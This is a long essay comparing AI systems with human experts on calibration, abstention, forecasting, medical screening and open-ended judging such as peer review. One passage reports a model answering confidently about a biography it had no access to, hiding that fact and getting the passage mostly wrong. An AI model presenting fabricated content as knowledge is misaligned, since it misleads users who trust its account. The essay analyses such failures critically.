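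Physicians did much worse in a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. They estimated the chance of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with a cough, who then had chest X-rays. When the physicians put the chance at nearly 90 percent, only about one patient in five had pneumonia. Caution may explain some of the overestimation, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but a number raised out of caution is no longer an estimate of how likely the disease is.

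Physicians' confidence can also have poor resolution. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists two easier and two harder cases. Accuracy fell from 55 percent on the easier cases to 6 percent on the harder ones, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. However, four written cases are a small sample of a physician's work, and in a clinic the physicians could have ordered more tests.

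Feedback is the usual explanation for why weather forecasters and physicians differ in calibration. Forecasters learn by the next day whether it rained and then make the same kind of forecast again, while physicians may never hear what happened to a patient they sent home. If this is right, calibration depends less on being an expert than on the feedback an expert gets, and it makes little sense to compare an AI system's calibration with that of "human experts" in general.

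*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and chatbots' confidence judgments about American football results, Oscar winners, trivia, university life and a drawing game. The chatbots' judgments were about as accurate as people's or slightly better, and both groups were generally overconfident. But people were better at adjusting their confidence after doing badly. In the drawing game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about ten of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. The participants weren't experts and the models are now old, so the comparison can't show whether a current system judges its own accuracy better than a physician does.

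### Agreeing with experts and being right

A system can match experts' probabilities without being calibrated. Suppose the physicians in the pneumonia study would have given each of 100 patients a 90 percent chance of having the disease, but only 20 have it. A system that also assigns each patient 90 percent matches the physicians exactly and has a Brier score of 0.65. A system that assigns each patient 20 percent differs from the physicians by 70 percentage points, but it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16.

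If researchers scored the two systems by closeness to expert opinion, they would pick the wrong one. Script concordance tests, which compare answers with those of an expert panel, can have this problem. A model that is more confident than the panel may lose marks because it is overconfident or because the panel is underconfident, and researchers can't tell which from the marks.

A system whose probabilities match those of well-calibrated experts will usually be well calibrated too. For example, a system that copied the Chicago forecasters' rain probabilities would be calibrated because the forecasters were. So before using experts' probabilities as a standard, researchers should check how well calibrated those experts are on questions with known answers.

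### Cooke's method

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method based on this idea. It tests experts first and then gives more weight to the opinions of those who do well, whereas the usual practice is to average everyone's opinions. Governments and companies use Cooke's method when they need numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the likely size of an eruption.

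Each expert gives three values for every unknown quantity. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance that it is below the highest. Some of the questions are "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values will fall below her lowest value, 45 percent between the lowest and the middle, 45 percent between the middle and the highest, and 5 percent above the highest.

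Cooke compares these expected shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄, with the observed shares, *s*₁ to *s*₄. For *N* seed questions he calculates

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions with ranges that are supposed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. If one true value falls below its range and one falls above, she gets the top score of 1. If three fall on each side, her score is about 0.10. If six fall on each side, her ranges contain the true value only 40 percent of the time, and her score is about 0.0000014.

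An expert could protect her calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also gives her an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores. Halving the width of every range adds only about 0.6 to the information score, so an expert can't make up for very poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

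The method depends on the seed questions resembling the real ones, which is hard to prove when the real answers are unknown. Critics have also asked whether the weights work on questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the results on the rest. The weighted combination beat a plain average in most of the 33 studies they examined.

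An AI system could answer the same seed questions as human experts and be weighted in the same way. The answers would need to be absent from its training data and from any website it can reach, or its calibration score would partly reflect memorized or looked-up answers. Models that share training data may also share mistakes, so giving each one full weight would count the same opinion more than once.

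Models can also answer thousands of seed questions, but a fair comparison has to give the model and the experts the same number. The calibration score falls as the evidence of miscalibration gets stronger, and the same degree of miscalibration produces much stronger evidence over 2,000 questions than over 20. Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions and its 90 percent ranges contain the truth 86 percent of the time, with equal numbers of misses at each end. Its score is about 0.0000005, which is lower than the score of the human expert whose ranges missed 12 of 20 true values, even though the model is far better calibrated.

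### When to say "I don't know"

A source that knows when it may be wrong can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not abstain when a reader asked about a passage in *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 copies and was apparently never put online. The reader, who had a copy, wanted the model's view of the book's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. Its answer called the description slightly generous and suggested why the biographer might have exaggerated. The answer did not disclose that the model had no access to the book, and it got almost nothing right about the passage. When the reader asked it to avoid unsubstantiated claims, the model acknowledged the problem at one reasoning setting and otherwise only called its conclusions more tentative. This single example can't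 show how often this happens.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame such guessing partly on how developers test their models. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

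OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini was slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A wrong answer loses three points at a threshold of 75 percent and nine points at 90 percent. At the 75 percent threshold, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong dose of a drug does more damage than a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

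Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint about existing tests when it launched its own benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company replaced that version in October 2026 with one of 3,000 questions and dropped questions that had become too easy. Models answer in their own words, without tools.

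The benchmark's most quoted figure is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. This means that the model gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it did not get right, not that 59 percent of its answers were false. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

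The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, it equals *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), so any one of the three can be calculated from the other two. The table combines the benchmark's current results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

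| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right answers among right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 | about 96% |

Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but had a lower net score because it gave over three times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.2 had the best net score, although its hallucination rate was five times Carbon's. That rate was high because Fable 5.2 left so few questions unanswered that a modest number of wrong answers accounted for more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

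The best model for a user depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The net score subtracts one point for each mistake, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme. Fable 5.2 scores higher than Carbon when the penalty is one or two points per mistake, but lower when it is more than about three. A pharmacist who wants a model to answer only when it is nearly certain might do best with Argon, even though it answered only about half the questions correctly.

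A low hallucination rate is also easy to get, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the benchmark at 8 percent. The same model's rate can also change with reasoning effort. Carbon's was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. Training can change the rate much more. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the *Doctor Fry* example, to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

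These figures compare models with one another, so they don't show whether a lawyer or a physician would guess less often. They also measure only whether a model answers. A model that answers whenever its confidence is 80 percent, and is right 80 percent of the time, is well calibrated, but each mistake still raises its hallucination rate. Researchers would also have to ask for the model's confidence in each answer to find out whether it is lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

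### Confident prose

Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help users, because they often see only the answer. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70 percent confident on each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, so its calibration error is zero. But if it begins every reply with "The answer is", someone who believes every answer will be wrong 30 percent of the time. DeVilling blames developers' use of human preferences in training, since people tend to prefer full, assured answers to hesitant ones. He would have models state an answer plainly above about 90 percent confidence, qualify it at medium confidence and stress the uncertainty below 60 percent.

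Confidence numbers can protect a patient even if he never sees them. A hospital can have its software send every diagnosis below 90 percent confidence to a second doctor, though this works only if the numbers are reliable. The objection still holds for a patient using a chatbot.

Researchers can also test how well a model's wording reflects its accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and had them include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". People rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, and a program trained on those ratings scored the Llama models' phrases. GPT-4o was wrong in 15 percent of its most strongly worded answers, with rates ranging from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. It got roughly 22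 percent of all the questions wrong, so strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than the words imply. The Llama models' accuracy hardly changed with the strength of their wording.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

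But readers interpret the same phrase differently. Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual people hard geography questions and the start of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They were more likely to disregard an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59 percent of its expressions of confidence were weak, but the risk of relying on a wrong answer remained high because readers discounted the hedges. A developer who wants "I think" to make people check an answer therefore has to test the phrase on speakers of each language.

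## Who is more accurate when later events settle the question?

In early 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus asked AI systems to predict the average price of regular petrol in the United States in April. No model could have seen the answer in its training data or found it online, because April hadn't happened yet. After the month ended, government figures put the price at $4.103 a gallon, so the forecasts could be scored without a panel of experts.

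Forecasting questions therefore avoid contamination and most disputes over the answer key, though some remain. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the site annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions, including one that was too ambiguous to settle. A single outcome also can't show whether a probability was right, since an event with a 30 percent chance will still sometimes happen, so comparing forecasters takes many questions, and often months of waiting for the outcomes.

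### Tests on past events

Developers who don't want to wait for events to unfold can ask a model about past events, giving it only information from before they happened. This is called backtesting, and the answers can leak to the model in two ways.

The model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to forget doesn't work well. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus' research and related work, cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier score between forecasts made while pretending not to know the outcome and forecasts made without knowing it. The outcome can also leak through a search engine. Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign by June, and the model is limited to pages dated before May. One of those pages may have a sidebar linking to a later story about her successor, or the search engine may have the wrong date for a page.

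Some early claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters relied on backtests. On 177 past Metaculus questions, a system by Phan and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But they had rescaled the system's probabilities and not the crowd's. Before rescaling, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score. Another researcher could not reproduce the result on different questions.

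A later system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions against 0.111 for top human forecasters. Its makers found leaks in 1.65 percent of its search results, and one leaked page can settle a question. If a system read 30 pages per question and the leaks were spread at random, about 39 percent of the questions would have at least one, though real leaks probably cluster in fewer questions. The makers also tested the system on 64 live questions, but they say these were too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than market prices.

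Backtests are still useful for choosing between two versions of a system, because leaked information about the outcomes often helps both. They are much weaker evidence that a system forecasts better than people, who made their forecasts without that information.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has compared people and AI systems on live questions since 2024. The AI entrants are bots, programs that gather news, pass it to one or more language models and submit a forecast. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to space. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their past accuracy, answered a random sample of 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

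Metaculus then picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer. If it had picked the bots that did best on the 99 shared questions, their luck on those questions would have counted as skill, as it did for the specialists on GPQA Diamond.

On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus also used medians for multiple-choice questions, rescaled to add up to 100 percent, and averaged the members' probability distributions for numerical ones. The bot team's score on a question was

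100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the bots said 60 percent and the professionals 50, the bots gained 18 points if the event occurred and lost 22 if it didn't. Unlike the Brier score, this scale has no limit on the loss from one question. A bot team that said 1 percent when the professionals said 10 would lose 230 points if the event occurred and gain fewer than 10 if it didn't.

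| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, for example 49 percent instead of 60 percent. A year later, the gap had nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 percent of the time.

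This tie doesn't show that the teams are equal. The last interval in the table, calculated from Wilson's published p-value, is wide enough to include a real lead of several points for either team. Even with the smaller variation in spring, measuring the gap to within one point would take nearly 1,300 shared questions. The average also doesn't reflect how the teams' results differed from question to question. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

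In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring. The tie also depends heavily on which bots are chosen. The median forecasts of all 274 summer entrants would have lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so the tie is no reason to trust any given bot. It doesn't apply to a plain chatbot either. The best of the simple bots that Metaculus built, which gave a model some news and a standard prompt, came 18th in spring.

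### First place in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, and entrants compete as individuals. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026), and another AI came second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). The scores had been close on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with a company that makes a rival bot.

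The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, warns that luck plays a large part. Rankings can also make a bot look better than it is, because most people answer only some of the questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd when ranked against 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3 percent. Among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, 33rd place is in the bottom half.

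### ForecastBench and the price on the page

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. A program generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

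In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions. Many more systems ranked above superforecasters on database questions, where quickly looking up many figures is a big help.

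However, the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the age of the human baseline among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

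It's also unclear how much of a score on market questions comes from the forecaster's own judgment. Each question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, which is in effect a crowd's forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who just submitted that price would score about 71 on ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50 percent scores 50.

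| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50 percent when they did not have the crowd's market price. When they had the price, they scored worse than they would have by copying it. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than copying the price would have. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that it seemed about right.

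Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to have added information to the market price, but the evidence is weak. The superforecasters' result on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A one-point difference on the index is far too small to show whether Cassi's system or the superforecasters are better.

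Superforecasters and Metaculus's professional forecasters are experts in forecasting but usually not in the subject of the question, so an economist might know more than any of them about next quarter's inflation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists in fields such as AI, climate and pandemics on 38 questions, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. A system that matches superforecasters may therefore match specialists on similar questions, though 38 questions is a small sample.

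### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientists also make forecasts when they decide which experiments are worth running. The best-known test of AI systems on this kind of forecasting is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took summaries of neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with different findings. Experts and models had to pick the real one. The models averaged 81 percent and the 171 experts averaged 63 percent (guessing would give 50). The experts who knew most about a question's topic reached 66 percent.

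This was a backtest, since the papers were already published. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised them and found none. But choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result from the design alone, and a model might pick the right one only because the altered text reads slightly less naturally. The models tested are also long out of date.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two ideas for improving an AI system would do better when someone tried both. They trained the model on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on pairs from papers published after its training data ended. On questions about language processing, the model was right 64 percent of the time and human experts 49 percent. OpenAI's o3, without the special training, did no better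 than guessing on the full test.

The experts did no better than guessing, so they failed Goldman's absolute test of expertise. The system was more accurate than the experts but still wrong about a third of the time. A laboratory might use it to decide which of two ideas to try first, but would be unwise to drop an idea based on its prediction alone.

### Hurricanes

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center publish an official forecast of each storm's path and strength, which can be checked within days against what the storm did. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) reports that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead, and predicted strength about as accurately.

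These official forecasts are partly the work of AI. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. Its forecasters could take the DeepMind model's predictions into account, but their own forecasts of storms' paths were less accurate than the model's. Before the season, however, they couldn't know which of their models would do best, and a forecaster who weighs several is less exposed when one of them fails badly.

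The 30 percent figure is also the largest lead at any forecast range, and it comes from part of one season. If a model misjudges the winds that steer a storm, all its forecasts for that storm may be off in the same direction. A hundred forecasts of five storms therefore contain much less information than a hundred forecasts of different storms.

### Mammograms

Checking the accuracy of breast cancer screening takes longer, because researchers have to follow the women who were told they were healthy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that did this for two years. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening.

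In one group of the trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and then two radiologists read each of the highest-risk mammograms and one read each of the others. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so we can't infer from its results how the AI would have performed alone.

| | With AI | Without AI |
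|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44 percent cut in image-reading work, according to ecancer's report on the trial (January 2026).

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because they include the ones that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive. They were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference of 11 cancers, but this was not statistically significant. With numbers this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13.

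AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the extra ones would probably not have otherwise come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to tell.

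### The questions nobody asks

Forecasting contests favour questions that resolve soon. All the questions in Metaculus' spring tournament resolved by May, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions settled so far lean toward the shortest horizons. Over a few weeks, the safest forecast is usually that little will change. Two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved "no", and the standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots includes a reminder that the world changes slowly. Accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones, such as a forecast for 2036.

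A long list of questions can also contain few independent events. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared a system by the startup Samaya with analysts' estimates of company earnings, and the system won 40 times out of 50. If the comparisons were independent and each side were equally likely to win, the chance of at least 40 wins would be about one in 80,000. But companies share an economy, and most large American companies report earnings above the analysts' estimates in most quarters. A program that only raised every estimate slightly might also win often. To rule out this explanation, a test would have to include such a program and run for several years, with at least one bad year among them.

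Forecasters can also be good at most subjects and poor at a particular one. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. Alexander's example is from summer 2026, when they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. Events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, but forecasters who keep missing in the same direction on a subject are miscalibrated on it, whatever their average score.

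Contest organisers also need questions with a clear answer, but the people who most need advice often have questions without one. For example, a government may want to know what will happen to crime if it cuts the police budget. It will either cut the budget or not, so nobody can see both outcomes. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

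## How are open-ended answers compared when only experts can judge them?

Much professional work has no single right answer, and often no later event shows whose version was better. Two lawyers can draft different contracts for the same sale, and both may be good. To compare an AI system with professionals at such work, researchers need a judge to read what each produced. The judge can pick the better of two pieces without knowing which is the system's, or mark each piece against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote beforehand.

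The result of a comparison depends on how much the judge notices. Experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use another AI model as the judge, which makes the result harder to trust.

### Choosing blind

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, is an example of blind choice. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. In one, an accountant has to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. Each task consists of a request, usually with files, and a professional's finished work, which took seven hours on average to produce.

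The AI model gets the same request and files as the human professional. Another professional from the same occupation then reviews the request and files, ranks the unlabelled pieces of work and explains the ranking. Each comparison took more than an hour. For the published results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three graders judged every attempt, for a total of 1,980 verdicts per model.

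Suppose a model wins 80 of 200 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 100. Its win rate is 40 percent, but its score is 45 percent if each tie counts as half a win and 50 percent if each tie counts as a full win. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard gives the win rate and the rate of wins plus ties separately. The two sides are level when wins equal losses, so this model is behind the professionals. Its 50 percent rate of wins plus ties could suggest otherwise to someone who sees only that figure, but the professionals score 60 percent by the same measure because the ties count for them too.

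In autumn 2025, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model on GDPval, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

A win rate also leaves out how serious the losses are. Suppose a system drafts 100 contracts and beats a lawyer on 90 of them because its layout is clearer, which is worth $100 to the client each time. In the other ten it omits a clause, which costs the client $50,000 each time. The system's win rate is 90 percent, but the client is $491,000 worse off than with the lawyer's drafts.

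*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval tasks to estimate the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy. It credits a system with a task's full dollar value for a win or tie and with nothing for a loss, so it gives no partial credit for work that is almost good enough and deducts nothing for work that does damage.

The graders' explanations help show how serious a loss was. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other three models they examined lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. An accountant can fix a badly formatted spreadsheet in minutes, but may have to redo one that ignores half the request. Graders could also record whether each piece of work was usable without changes, which would distinguish a narrow loss from a serious failure.

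### Marking against a rubric

OpenAI's *FrontierScience*, for example, uses rubrics to grade answers to its research tasks. Each task would take a researcher at least three to five hours. The scientist who wrote the task also wrote its ten-point rubric, and at least two other specialists reviewed both. Each item on the rubric is a condition that an answer either meets or fails, such as containing a particular equation. An answer that scores at least seven points counts as a success.

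A rubric makes the judge check every item, so a fluent answer that skips a step loses the points for that step. It also shows where an answer went wrong. But it gives points only for what its writer foresaw, so a chemist who found a better route to the same compound might score badly. A judge choosing blind between two answers could give credit for the better route.

The pass mark can also distort a comparison. A model that scores six on every task has a success rate of zero. A model that scores seven on half the tasks and zero on the rest has a success rate of 50 percent, although its average score is 3.5.

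GPT-5 graded the answers and was also one of the models being graded. It succeeded on 25 percent of the research tasks, the same as GPT-5.2. OpenAI says model and human judges did not differ meaningfully when they used the rubrics. This is plausible, since checking whether an equation is present takes less judgment than deciding which of two essays is better.

The scores were low partly by design, because OpenAI discarded or rewrote research tasks that its own models did well on. The public set has only 60 research tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could move a score of 25 percent by up to about 11 points either way. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these launch scores do not show how well GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

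### The Harvard study of peer review

Before a journal publishes a paper, other researchers in the field usually read the draft and report on its faults, a process called peer review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human reports with AI-written ones on every eligible submission to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they send it to a journal. The 124 papers had 134 human reports, since ten papers had two.

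Experts in each field chose the reviewers. The service paid the reviewers well, asked them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half, and told them that good work could lead to more assignments. They were probably harder to beat than a journal's usual referees, who are often unpaid and in a hurry. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their human report high or very high.

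Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a report on each paper, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared it with the human report. GPT-5.5 saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a report won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI report won 132 pairs and the human report none. The other two pairs were undecided because GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed. A judge that chose at random would have left about half the pairs undecided, so GPT-5.5 was responding consistently to something in the reports, though that may not have been their quality.

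Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors also judged ten pairs of reports each, without knowing that an AI model had written one report in each pair. They chose the AI report in 26 of 30 judgments. The editors appear to have read the same ten pairs, so their judgments provide less information than judgments of 30 different pairs would.

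The papers' authors made no such choice, because they rated only the human reports. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) describes mixed results from surveys of authors elsewhere. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference where every paper sent for full review received an AI report as well as human ones, authors preferred the AI reports in more categories than they preferred the human ones. In another study, authors rated human reports higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

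King and Worthington did not test publication decisions or track what authors did with the reviewers' advice. rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard. A report can list 20 useful corrections without helping an editor decide whether the paper is important enough to publish.

The study's best evidence of quality is a check of the reports' claims against the papers. According to EconoTimes, 57 of 1,039 claims in the AI reports were wrong (5.5 percent), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reports (15.9 percent). A claim counted as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it. This rule favours vague criticism, since nothing in a paper can contradict a remark that its theory needs more development. Still, the nearly threefold difference is large, and it doesn't depend on which report reads better.

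The result was less one-sided when specialists judged reviews point by point. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6 percent of papers, and at least as good as the lowest-rated human's on 73.4 percent. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the humans did, but were correct less often.

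Several differences could explain the gap between the studies. GPT-5.2 is older than Opus 4.8, the papers came from other fields, and the top-rated reviewer is harder to beat than a typical one. The kind of judge may also matter. The 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms, while the three editors chose between whole reports without having read the papers.

### What a judge notices

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other critics' complaint that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Li objects that anyone who hasn't read a paper closely can't tell how deep a review of it goes. A judge in that position has to rely on the review's visible features, such as its length, organisation and apparent thoroughness.

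Length sways people's judgments. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference in which readers rated reviews higher when researchers had padded them with text that added no information. AI models write long reports easily, but according to Turner, Claude's reports kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reports of similar length, so padding can't explain the whole result.

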